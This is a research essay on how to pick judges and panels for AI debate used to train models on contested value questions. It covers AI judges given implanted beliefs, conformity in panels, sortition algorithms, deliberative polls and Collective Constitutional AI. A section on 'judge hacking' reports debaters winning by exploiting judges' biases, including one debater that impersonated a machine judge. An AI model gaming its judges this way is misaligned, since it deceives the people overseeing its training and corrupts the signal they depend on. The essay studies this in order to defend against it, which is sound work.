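| Who decides | Right prior view, before debate | Mistaken prior view, before debate | Right prior view, after debate | Mistaken prior view, after debate | Gap after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human judge | 61.7 | 20.0 | 70.2 | 44.4 | 26 points |
| Three humans, majority vote | 66.7 | 19.4 | 83.3 | 41.7 | 42 points |
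| Three AI judges, majority vote | 88.9 | 12.1 | 95.5 | 12.1 | 83 points |
| Seven AI judges, majority vote | 88.4 | 16.7 | 91.9 | 20.7 | 71 points |

For panels, "prior view" means the view that most members held.

Talking to each other did not make the human judges more accurate. After reading a debate and answering alone, 127 of them joined online chat rooms of two to four people, each with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% with the debate. After three to ten minutes of discussion it was 62.2%, because six people had switched to the right answer and seven had switched away from it. Their confidence still rose, from 66 to 71. In another version, each human talked with two AI judges, one for each answer, and human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

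These were short conversations among people who knew little about the topic, so they probably had little to tell each other that the debaters hadn't already covered. On the prognosis question, a nurse or someone who had cared for a dying parent would bring experience that the others lacked. The null result is weak evidence about discussions that include people with such experience.

### AI judges with implanted beliefs

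With AI judges, researchers can control what each panel member believes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they did this mainly through the model's standing instructions, which gave it a correct or mistaken general view and told it to change its mind only for sufficiently strong reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly kept the view it was given. With the correct view, its accuracy rose from 91.4% before the debate to 93.4% after it. With the mistaken view, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, so if anything the debate reinforced its error.

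Other models varied. GPT-5.2 became more extreme in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest to correct, but with a mistaken view implanted, its accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

In the panel experiments, the researchers built two three-judge panels for each debate that differed only in the belief implanted in one judge. That belief determined whether two of the judges held the correct view or only one did. Panels voted for the true answer 95.5% of the time when the majority held the correct view and 12.1% of the time when the majority held the mistaken one. Because both panels judged the same debates, their composition decided most of these verdicts.

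That 83-point gap is not a reliable estimate for people. In the rooms where one human talked with two AI judges, judges whose prior views were right were more accurate than those whose prior views were mistaken, by 62 to 66 points among the AI judges and 27 to 32 among the humans. Part of the AI gap comes from the model following its instructions, which told it both to answer from its assigned perspective and to give that perspective up if the arguments were good enough. But simulated judges can also be more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the humans. A developer can't learn how a different panel would have voted by giving personas to a model, unless someone has checked the personas against real people on similar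 questions.

Increasing the panel from three AI judges to seven did not reliably change final accuracy under any decision method. With majority voting, for example, accuracy went from 53.8% to 56.3%. We would expect this if most errors come from beliefs the judges share.

Mixing different kinds of judge had more effect, at least when the judges deliberated. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1% during deliberation, though this could be due to chance. Panels that combined several models, each with a different demographic persona, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Both kinds of panel had the same near-even split of implanted beliefs, so the benefit came from some other difference between the judges. The researchers can't tell whether the models or the personas produced it, and they didn't test whether mixed panels also do better when they vote without deliberating.

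Deliberation among identical judges mostly produced conformity. In three-judge panels, a judge who was in the minority after the debate changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, the minority gave way 53.8% of the time and overall accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. (They counted panels that failed to agree, about 4% of the total, as wrong.)

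In panels of identical judges, minority judges gave way less often when they were wrong than when they were right. Those implanted with the correct view abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those implanted with the mistaken view switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels the pattern was reversed, with figures of 18.7% and 25.8%. Mixing made a statistically clear difference only with seven judges, where 27.8% of the mistaken minority judges switched to the correct answer, compared with 8.6% in panels of identical judges.

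These rates come from AI judges, and people may conform more or less readily. Conformity matters more for values than for facts. Nothing is lost when discussion brings a factual panel's minority to the right answer, but a panel discussing the dying patient may vote 90 to 10 when its judges' separate verdicts were 60 to 40. The training signal will then contain a near-consensus that is partly due to social pressure.

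### Judge hacking

Researchers call it "judge hacking" when debaters learn to win by exploiting a judge's errors or biases instead of by being right. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Alice used a crude version that worked on a machine judge, writing comments that impersonated it. With human judges, training might reward confident jargon or flattery. Because training strengthens whatever wins, the errors these tactics cause don't average out over many debates as ordinary mistakes do.

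According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, another 2026 paper by Voudouris, with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, makes the theoretical case for diverse juries as a defence. Members of a diverse jury are less likely to share the same systematic error.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a misleading argument fools one kind of judge 90% of the time and other kinds 20% of the time. It would win a majority 97% of the time against three judges of the susceptible kind, but 33% of the time against one susceptible judge and two of other kinds. This assumes that the judges' errors are independent and that the debater has no more effective argument. Training a debater against a mixed panel would reward arguments that fool most kinds of judge at once, and if such arguments exist, diversity gives little protection.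 The debaters in the experiments with AI panels argued assigned positions and weren't trained against the panels, so the results don't show how well panels resist debaters trained to fool them.

Some presentational tricks seem to work on people in general. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's case to make it longer, fill it with jargon, add logical fallacies, or exploit people's tendency to anchor on what they read early. They registered their hypotheses in advance and paid participants a bonus for the right answer.

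The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that had it, whether or not that side was right. None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself, so the evidence is for the four as a group. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so they tested promising tricks rather than a random selection of rhetoric. The longer version also gave an extra supporting reason, so some people may have preferred it for its content.

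Speaking order mattered more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This 22-point gap is nearly as large as the one between judges with correct and mistaken prior views in the 507-person experiment, although the tasks were different. A developer can easily remedy this by generating each debate in both orders and showing each version to half the panel. AI judges need the same precaution, though the direction of their bias varies. Small open-source models in the 507-person paper favoured the argument that came first, while the AI judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns.

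Liu and colleagues found that the 88 participants who correctly identified which side's presentation was biased chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. If the rate was lower because spotting a trick weakens its effect, a panel with more people who spot tricks should be harder to mislead. But only about 30% of participants identified the biased side, so a panel of three people chosen at random would include two or more such people about one time in five.

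Noticing a trick is a skill, and a developer has good reason to select judges for it, but that reason doesn't extend to differences in outlook. A debater who wins over family-first judges by describing how relatives share the burden of a diagnosis has appealed to something they value, and it would be odd to call that hacking unless the debater invented the relatives. Other arguments fall in between because they are true but chosen for their emotional force. A developer who looks only at the votes can't tell which kind of persuasion produced them. The method that Liu and colleagues used would help here because it changes the presentation while keeping the evidence the same, and a verdict that depends on jargon is suspect whatever the question is about.

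Of these experiments, only *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* concerned moral questions, and it had no human judges. The researchers assembled 145 contested scenarios and recorded which side each debating model preferred. They then gave the model a description of a judge likely to hold the opposite view, such as a vindictive man who favors vigilante justice, and let it choose a side. The models tended to side with the judge described to them. But the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not play that character and was told to stay objective, so the experiment shows how debaters choose sides, not whether a judge with that outlook would have ruled for them.

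The same experiment suggests a source of bias that changing the panel would not remove. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured, even though another AI judge rated their arguments for the opposite side as better written. In training, both debaters are often copies of one model. If that model leans towards telling patients the truth, every panel may hear a slightly more persuasive case for telling.

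### Rating panels and bail magistrates

People who label online comments as toxic have no answer key, and their backgrounds affect what they find offensive. Even after researchers allow for careless work, more than a third of annotators, on average, disagree with any given "toxic" label. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) presented an early system that lets its user decide whose judgments count.

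Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label an unlabelled comment. The user specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided evenly between four racial groups. The system fills the seats with annotators who match, predicts each one's label and combines the predictions, then repeats this with other annotators to see how much the outcome depends on which individuals it drew. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the result.

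Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries using jury learning, a method that predicts how a chosen mix of annotators would classify a comment. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members that a large toxicity dataset produces by default. These changes altered the classification of 14% of comments.

So even a large change in who judges left 86% of the classifications unchanged. This is unsurprising, because a typical stream of comments includes many that nearly everyone would classify the same way. Debates about contested values would contain fewer easy cases, because a developer would choose questions that people disagree on, so the share of reversals would probably be higher. The jury votes were also predicted by a model, and nobody assembled the juries to check them. Gordon and colleagues predicted individual annotators'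 ratings with an average error of 0.62 on the rating scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 22,000 real bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, a magistrate had to decide whether to recommend releasing the defendant without a cash payment. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time.

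The gap between 76% and 55% suggests lasting differences between magistrates. The cases matched only on recorded facts such as age and criminal history, so unrecorded details that magistrates heard could explain some of the inconsistency. But those details should affect a magistrate's agreement with herself about as much as her agreement with colleagues, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers could reproduce most magistrates' decisions with a few simple rules, which differed between magistrates. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

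These officials decided individually, not as panels, and were supposed to be applying the same law. If trained people with a common legal standard differ this much, a developer shouldn't expect a short instruction such as "choose the better answer" to make lay judges agree on how much weight to give privacy or family duty.

### A test on questions of value

The 507-person experiment did not cover value questions, because topics on which people already hold strong views often lack a verifiable answer. An experiment on such a topic could show that debate changes minds, but not that it improves judgment. The researchers plan a separate study of subjective questions with different measures.

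What matters for choosing a panel, though, is whether judges change their minds. It is not known how often judges with different outlooks favour each answer after a debate, but researchers can measure this without an answer key. A direct test could use the prognosis question and others like it. Some weeks beforehand, researchers would give participants a questionnaire to find out whether they put autonomy or family first, without mentioning the cases to come. They would then randomly assign each participant to read either a debate or only the two proposed answers with a neutral description of the case, and everyone would vote alone.

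If reading a debate brings judges with different outlooks closer together, the gap between their votes will be smaller among those who read it. Suppose that 80% of autonomy-first judges and 30% of family-first judges favour "tell" without a debate, and that reading one changes this to 70% and 40%, so the gap falls from 50 points to 30. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that 20-point fall on one question, the researchers would need about 160 people of each outlook in each condition, or 640 in all. If the gap fell by only ten points, they would need about 2,500 in all.

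The researchers should also vary the speaking order and rewrite some arguments, as Liu and colleagues did, to see how much of any shift in the judges' verdicts comes from presentation. A few factual questions with known answers, mixed in with the others, would identify judges who weren't reading carefully. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the debate had changed their views or only their votes that day.

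Finally, the researchers could combine the individual votes into panels of different make-up and count how many majorities change on each question. They would need a range of questions, because a single case such as the prognosis might happen to sit near 50%. They should choose the questions before seeing the votes, so that they don't select the ones most likely to divide the panels. To test conformity, they could then put some participants into mixed groups and others into groups with a single outlook, and compare each person's vote before and after a group discussion.

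## Representative samples of the public

The main appeal of a representative sample is that a developer could seat autonomy-first and family-first judges in the same proportions as the public, rather than deciding how many of each to include. But the developer still has to choose which population the panel should match, on which characteristics, and how closely.

### Representative of whom, and in what respect

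For a chatbot, the population to sample could be the people of one country, the system's users, or everyone it might affect. Suppose, using invented figures, that autonomy-first people make up 50% of the developer's home country, 65% of the chatbot's users and 35% of the world's adults. If 80% of autonomy-first judges and 30% of family-first judges back "tell", as in the prognosis example, support for "tell" would be 55%, 62.5% and 47.5% in perfect samples of the three populations, so only the world sample would have a majority for "withhold".

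Users are the easiest people to reach, but a chatbot's replies also affect people who never use it, such as the daughter whose worried father wants to read her messages.

Organisers usually select for gender, age, education and a few other characteristics relevant to the topic. They set a quota for each category, with a minimum and maximum number of seats. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 40-person panel that must include between 19 and 21 women.

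Quotas should be tighter when an error would move the verdict further. If support for "tell" is 50 points higher among autonomy-first judges than among those with the other outlook, a panel with five points too many autonomy-first judges will overstate support for "tell" by 2.5 points. That hardly matters if 70% of the public favours one side, but it could matter if only 51% does. On a panel of 12, each judge accounts for more than eight percentage points, so a tight match isn't feasible anyway.

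### From invitation to panel

Random selection is routine in citizens' assemblies, which bring people together to learn about a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland held one before legalising same-sex marriage and another before legalising abortion. Political theorists call selecting members at random sortition, and they call assemblies and similar bodies mini-publics.

Organisers start by inviting thousands of people at random. Flanigan and colleagues put the usual response rate at 2% to 5%. Some groups, such as graduates, tend to volunteer more often than others, so a computer program then draws from the volunteers a panel that meets every quota.

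Quotas make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. If 75 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and graduates must fill exactly half of a 20-seat panel, each graduate has a 13% chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a 40% chance. Someone who belongs to several over-represented categories can have almost no chance. Older selection programs made the chances more unequal than the quotas required, because they filled seats one at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, and the older program gave at least one of them a chance of 0.03% or less.

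Flanigan and colleagues replaced this with an algorithm called LEXIMIN. It makes the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. It builds a list of panels that meet the quotas and assigns each one a probability, adding another panel whenever that would make the volunteers' chances more equal. Then it draws one panel from the list using those probabilities. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%. Organisers can also hold the draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, they numbered 1,000 panels from 000 to 999 and drew the three digits from lottery machines. Each volunteer could look up how many of the panels included them.

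Because the list is fairly short, it can tie some volunteers' chances of selection closely together, a problem De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition*. Their alternative gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. This is equivalent to drawing groups at random until one meets the quotas, but their program gets the same result much faster. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real lotteries. The panels were more varied than LEXIMIN's, but the volunteers' chances were less equal. In the lotteries where the researchers could compare the two methods, the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN.

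All of these programs work on the volunteers. None of them does anything about the 95% or more who never replied.

### Same demographics, different outlooks

People with different moral outlooks may volunteer at different rates, and demographic quotas may not correct for this. Suppose half the population is autonomy-first and half family-first, in every age group, region and level of education. The organisers invite 4,000 people to join a panel on end-of-life care. Of the family-first people, 6% accept, perhaps because more of them have nursed a relative, while 3% of the autonomy-first people accept. The pool then has 120 family-first volunteers and 60 autonomy-first ones, with the same two-to-one ratio in every demographic group. The program can meet every demographic quota exactly, and the panel will still be only about one-third autonomy-first. The panel will give "tell" 47%, whereas the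 public would have given it 55%.

Real lotteries offer some evidence about characteristics without quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz dropped one category at a time, such as age, from the organisers' quotas and checked how often the resulting panels would still have met the dropped quota by chance. For many combinations of lottery and category, programs like LEXIMIN could never meet it, because none of the panels on their lists did. De Azevedo and Gölz's own method did better, but it still draws from the same volunteers, so it couldn't have corrected the two-to-one ratio in the example.

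A developer could set a quota on moral outlook by asking volunteers a few moral questions when they sign up, but would need to know how common each outlook is in the population. A census records age and sex but not whether people put family before autonomy, so the figure would have to come from a survey, which also misses people who don't respond. The relevant outlook also changes with the question, so a quota that balances judges for debates about prognosis may do nothing to balance them for debates about parents and teenagers.

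Volunteers could also lie about their characteristics. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) lists resistance to manipulation among the ideals that a simple lottery serves. LEXIMIN is weak on this point because, as the pool grows, people who lie can raise their chance of a seat to nearly 100%. An organiser can ask for proof of age, but volunteers have no way to prove that they are family-first.

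Leaving the topic out of the invitation would help, and is easy when a panel will judge debates on many subjects. A developer could also measure panelists' outlooks after selection and reweight their votes. In the example, counting each autonomy-first vote as 1.5 and each family-first vote as 0.75 brings the result back to 55%. Reweighting relies on the same uncertain population figure, and it means telling some judges that their votes count half as much as others'.

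### Groups too small to get a seat

Random selection can leave a small group out altogether. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the chance that a random panel of 12 has no member of it is 0.95¹², or 54%. On a panel of 100, the chance is 0.6%. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of at least one member needs 59 judges. Even on a panel of 100, the group will usually have anywhere from one seat to nine, depending on chance.

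A quota can give any group the organisers think of the right number of seats, but people belong to several groups at once. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) observes that a panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people may still have too few young women. Setting a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible. Two sexes, six age bands, three levels of education, ten regions and four income bands make 1,440 combinations, far more than there are seats. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes that organisers can choose a few combinations to protect, such as gender with race, and set ordinary quotas for the rest.

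Leaving a small group off a panel can matter more when judges discuss the debate than when they only vote. A group with 5% of the seats can shift the vote split by at most five percentage points, so its absence rarely changes the majority verdict. In a discussion, though, one person who knows something the others don't could change many votes.

### Why let a sample decide?

The case for using a random sample as the panel has three premises.

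1. The people who will live with a system's value judgments have equal claims to shape them.
2. A lottery respects equal claims.
3. A random sample that has heard the arguments comes close to what the whole public would conclude under good conditions.

Equal claims are plausible when everyone has a similar stake. Most people, for example, will at some point be a dying patient or the relative of one. Equality is harder to defend when the stakes are unequal. A teenager has more to lose than a pensioner without children from a chatbot that helps parents read their children's private messages. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires chances in proportion to the strength of people's claims. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, which works from his account, adds that a procedure also expresses how much the organisers respect those claims, so people with stronger ones could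 object to an equal chance of selection. But someone would have to measure the claims, and if the developer did so, its own values would again shape the panel. Giving claims equal weight is a reasonable starting point, though particular cases can justify departing from it.

Whether a lottery respects equal claims depends partly on whether fairness is about people's chances or about what they end up with. A panel of 1,000 drawn from 50 million adults gives each a one in 50,000 chance of being chosen but leaves 49,999,000 with no say, whereas an election guarantees everyone a tiny say. AI debates can improve these odds because there are so many of them. If a developer drew a new panel of 1,000 for each of a thousand questions, an adult's chance of getting one of the million seats would be about 2%. But the chances are equal only if people are equally able to accept, and someone who works nights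 or looks after a parent may have to decline.

The political scientist James Fishkin is the main source of the claim that an informed sample shows what an informed public would think, and he has tested it for decades through deliberative polls. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample, gives everyone balanced briefing materials, and brings them together for a weekend or so. Participants talk in small groups with moderators and question competing experts, then answer the same survey questions again. Fishkin argues that an ordinary poll mostly records people's impressions of headlines, since one voter among millions has little reason to study pension policy.

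Japan held a deliberative poll on pensions in 2011, when the government was considering replacing the state scheme with individual investment accounts. Support for the change fell from 69% of participants before deliberation to 29% afterwards. According to Fishkin, they had realised that they would carry the investment risk themselves.

A 40-point swing is strong evidence that the first figure didn't reflect a settled view, but weaker evidence that the whole country would have reached 29%, which nobody can test directly. That inference holds only if the sample matches the public on whatever affects how people respond to the arguments, including outlook, and the briefing is fair. A second random sample with different moderators and experts could test part of this. If its figure were far from 29%, the result would depend heavily on how the organisers ran the event.

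Even if all three premises hold, it may not follow that the panel should decide, because sampling alone doesn't give it the public's authority. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines a computer called Landru that makes exactly the laws a fully informed public would choose. He thinks something would still be missing, because the public never authorised those laws. An assistant who orders new furniture without asking has wronged their employer, even if the employer was going to order the same furniture. Slater accepts that a community could authorise such decisions, perhaps by a vote, provided that someone can explain them to its members.

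### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that giving mini-publics the power to decide would make a democracy less legitimate. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she writes that a mini-public is supposed to be both a mirror, because it resembles the population, and a filter, because deliberation removes uninformed opinions. She argues that its defenders can't rely on both.

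If supporters of a representative sample defend it as a filter, they care about the quality of the decision, and copying the population is very unlikely to always produce the best panel. Experts might do better, or a panel that includes foreigners, or one that leaves out people with a bias, as courts do when they select a jury. If supporters defend the sample as a mirror of the public, the problem is that deliberation makes it less representative the more it changes members' minds. The sample resembles the public on Friday evening, but by Sunday its members have changed their views and the people they speak for have not.

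Lafont has a further point, which would apply even if deliberation changed nobody's mind. Although a sample can resemble the public as a whole, its majority on a contested question cannot resemble every citizen, because some of the sample heard the same arguments and voted the other way. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont says that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made after considering the relevant information. A Japanese voter who wanted an investment account and stayed at home that weekend doesn't know whether she would have changed her mind.

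Fishkin replies that her deference need not be blind. Organisers can publish the reasons that moved the participants, and in Japan there was an obvious one. He also says that the government has to decide somehow. The polls before and after deliberation both leave out nearly everyone, so it can only choose which to listen to, and he argues that no one would prefer a jury's opinion from before the trial. In the long run he would like to involve the whole population through a national holiday on which people are paid to deliberate in their own communities.

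Lafont had anticipated the point about reasons. She argues that a citizen who reads them and agrees is trusting her own judgment, not the mini-public's, and that many who read them will disagree. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Fishkin's second point. Someone has to decide what the chatbot tells the dying patient, and if a panel doesn't, a developer's staff probably will. Lafont accepts that mini-publics are more representative than judges, experts or politicians. Her argument also concerns laws, which people have to obey, while a patient who dislikes one chatbot can often try another.

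Other replies take a middle position. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, argues that people reasonably take account of others' judgments in many ways short of blind deference. Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, propose "semi-blind" deference, in which a mini-public's recommendation is a trustworthy signal for some citizens but not for others. Hélène Landemore goes further in *Open Democracy*, which, according to the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, separates representation from elections and puts ordinary citizens at the centre of government. If Landemore is right, a panel doesn't need to be elected to represent people, though a citizen might still not know whether its decisions would match her own.

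For a panel of judges, part of that uncertainty is measurable. Lafont agrees with Goodin that someone who defers to a majority because she expects to get her way more often under majority rule isn't deferring blindly. When the lay panel split 55 to 45 for "tell", a citizen who knew nothing about her own outlook could estimate a 55% chance that she would have agreed with the majority. But only 30% of the family-first judges voted "tell". If the developer published the votes by outlook, a family-first citizen could see that her own chance of agreeing was closer to 30%. She would then no longer be blind, and she would have a good reason to reject the verdict.

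Lafont sees a use for mini-publics, as long as they advise and don't decide. If an informed sample comes to agree with a minority, the minority can use that to reopen the argument with everyone else. A developer could also treat a panel's verdict as advice, publishing it with the debate and inviting objections before training on it.

### Reading a debate instead of talking

Judges of an AI debate normally read it and vote alone, so much of the evidence about mini-publics doesn't transfer directly. The Japanese participants had briefing papers, small groups, moderators and experts, and we can't tell from the two polls which of these changed their minds. Of these, a panel that reads a transcript has at best an equivalent of the experts. Its verdict shows what the public would think after reading an argument between two AI systems, which is narrower than what Fishkin claims.

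The largest loss is that judges can't raise considerations of their own. A woman who translated for her mother at the hospital can tell the other members of a mini-public what it was like to pass on a diagnosis, but judges of a debate hear about that only if a debater thinks it will win votes.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes a similar complaint about the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that looks for common ground between people who disagree. Participants privately write their opinions, the system drafts statements for the group, and participants privately rank and criticise the drafts. Palomo Hernández objects that this reduces people to producing and evaluating opinions, and leaves no shared space for politics. A debate judge doesn't even produce an opinion for others to read. Still, the system's designers say shared views emerged on divisive questions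 among people who never spoke to each other, so working alone doesn't rule out a change of mind.

Having judges vote alone also has advantages. It removes the pressure to conform, and reading a short debate takes minutes, while a deliberative poll takes a weekend. People who could never give up that much time may be able to take part, which should make the volunteers more typical of the public. A developer can also afford hundreds of judges, enough that a group making up 5% of the population will almost certainly be represented.

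To recover some of what is lost, a developer might ask panel members before the debate what they think it should cover, and require both debaters to respond to the concerns of people with each outlook. The daughter who translated could then put her question to the debaters, but still not to the other judges.

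## What Collective Constitutional AI and alignment assemblies have shown

Since 2023, several organisations have asked samples of the public how AI systems should behave. In the best-documented case, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, trained a language model on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, who describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), believe it was the first model of its kind. The participants did not judge debates, but the project covered every step from recruiting people to testing a finished model, so we can see where the make-up of the sample mattered and where the organisers' own decisions did.

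The project used Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A model compares two replies to the same prompt under a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices become the training signal. The judge is therefore an AI model, and the public influences it only through the principles it is given. A panel could influence an AI judge of debates in the same way.

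### From 1,002 people to 75 principles

A survey company supplied 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and location. The company did not track race, so the researchers could not match the sample on race. They also did not match it on political or moral outlook.

Two screening questions narrowed the pool further, to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But hearing of a product is a much weaker condition than having recently read about it and discussed it. The filter excluded people who never discuss chatbots, even though they may still get a prognosis from one.

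The organisers asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants did this on Polis, an online platform where people post short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. In all they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.)

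The researchers started with 21 "seed" statements because participants in pilots without examples had been confused about what to write. Seven of the seeds came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made much difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But nine of the 21 appear in the final constitution, either nearly unchanged or merged with similar statements from participants. That may only mean that the researchers guessed well what people would accept.

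Moderation reduced the 1,127 statements to 275. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything irrelevant, and reworded clumsy statements where they could. Much of what they cut was probably no loss. But they also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, for the technical reason that the model had no means of reporting anything, even though a panel might disagree about whether an AI system should inform on its user.

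After choosing which statements to keep, three researchers merged those that overlapped, so that an idea would not count for more just because many people had posted it. For example, three statements about accessibility for disabled people became one. The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that…". The resulting constitution had 75 principles, all weighted equally, although some surely mattered more to participants than others.

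### How Polis finds consensus

The step that matters most for panels was choosing which statements to keep. Polis infers people's outlook from their votes rather than asking about it. A statistical method called principal components analysis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. A clustering program then divides the map into groups of neighbours, and in this project it found two. The groups need not correspond to political parties or demographic categories, and the researchers chose not to check, partly to protect participants' privacy.

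Each statement then gets a score called group-aware consensus, which is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a "pass" lowers it as much as a "disagree" does. The researchers kept statements with scores of about 0.723 or more.

To see how this affects a question of value, suppose Polis's two groups were autonomy-first and family-first people, and they voted on four statements about the dying patient. People vote on each statement separately, so someone can agree with several. The figures are again invented.

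| Statement | Autonomy-first who agree | Family-first who agree | Everyone, equal groups | Everyone, 80:20 panel | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient | 80% | 30% | 55% | 70% | 0.24 |
| Withhold the prognosis | 20% | 70% | 45% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Tell her if she has asked twice | 98% | 70% | 84% | 92% | 0.69 |
| Ask how much she wants to know | 90% | 85% | 88% | 89% | 0.77 |

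Only the last statement reaches 0.723. The two contested answers and the compromise with 84% support all fall far short, because a statement can reach that score only if at least 72.3% of each group agrees with it.

The group-aware consensus score does not depend on the relative sizes of the groups, provided that both outlooks are present and Polis identifies them as groups. It is the same for a panel with equal groups as for one that is 80% autonomy-first, whereas under majority voting the choice between those panels could reverse the verdict on the prognosis. However, group-aware consensus does not settle whether to "tell" or "withhold".

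That condition may not hold. If only a fifth of the panel were family-first, the program might divide people along some other line and leave the same 80:20 mix in both groups. "Tell her if she has asked twice" would then score 0.92 × 0.92, or 0.85, and pass easily even though nearly a third of family-first people object. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. A statement with 88% support in every group scores 0.77 with two groups and 0.68 with three.

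The organisers set the cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, partly to reduce the risk that training would fail. So the number of ideas in Anthropic's own document determined how much agreement a public statement needed. The median statement scored 0.70, just under the cut-off, and the scores were fairly noisy. The 275 statements had about 139 votes each on average. If those votes came equally from the two groups, a score near the cut-off would have a standard error of about 0.05, so a second sample of the same kind of people would probably have produced a somewhat different list.

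### What the filter removed

The seed statements give a rough test of this filter, because the researchers had tagged eight of the 21 as potentially controversial before anyone voted. Only one of the eight, a statement against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the final constitution. The other seven include statements that an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, that it should protect free speech even when the content is offensive, and that it should support democracy. Of the 13 untagged statements, nine have close counterparts.

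Two opposing seed statements failed because the two groups disagreed about them. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Family-first and autonomy-first judges have a similar dispute.

Huang and colleagues are more hopeful about the votes. They calculated a polarisation index for every statement, which is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when agreement and disagreement are equal. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to roughly 85% agreeing and 10% disagreeing. They conclude that there is common ground on how chatbots should behave, and that public participation might overcome partisan divisions. They calculated the index before removing statements that lacked consensus, so the removal did not create this agreement. But many of the statements were as general as "AI should be respectful", which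 few people would vote against.

The surviving principles do little to settle the hard cases. For the worried father, one principle favours the reply that "least invades privacy" and another favours the one most helpful to the user. For the dying patient, the principles on truthfulness and human autonomy favour telling her, while those on promoting good mental health and being "least scary" could favour keeping quiet. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, so on a contested question the weight given to each of the public's principles depends on the judge model.

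### The model trained on the public's principles

The researchers trained one model with the public's constitution and another with Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. By their count, the two documents shared roughly half their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic's included principles that the public's did not, such as avoiding any impression of medical authority.

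The choice of constitution made almost no difference to the models' ability. The public model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the in-house model scored 72.4%. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the public model scored 85.6% and the in-house model 85.2%. Human raters found them about equally helpful. The in-house model did slightly better on harmlessness, with a lead that was only just statistically significant and equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

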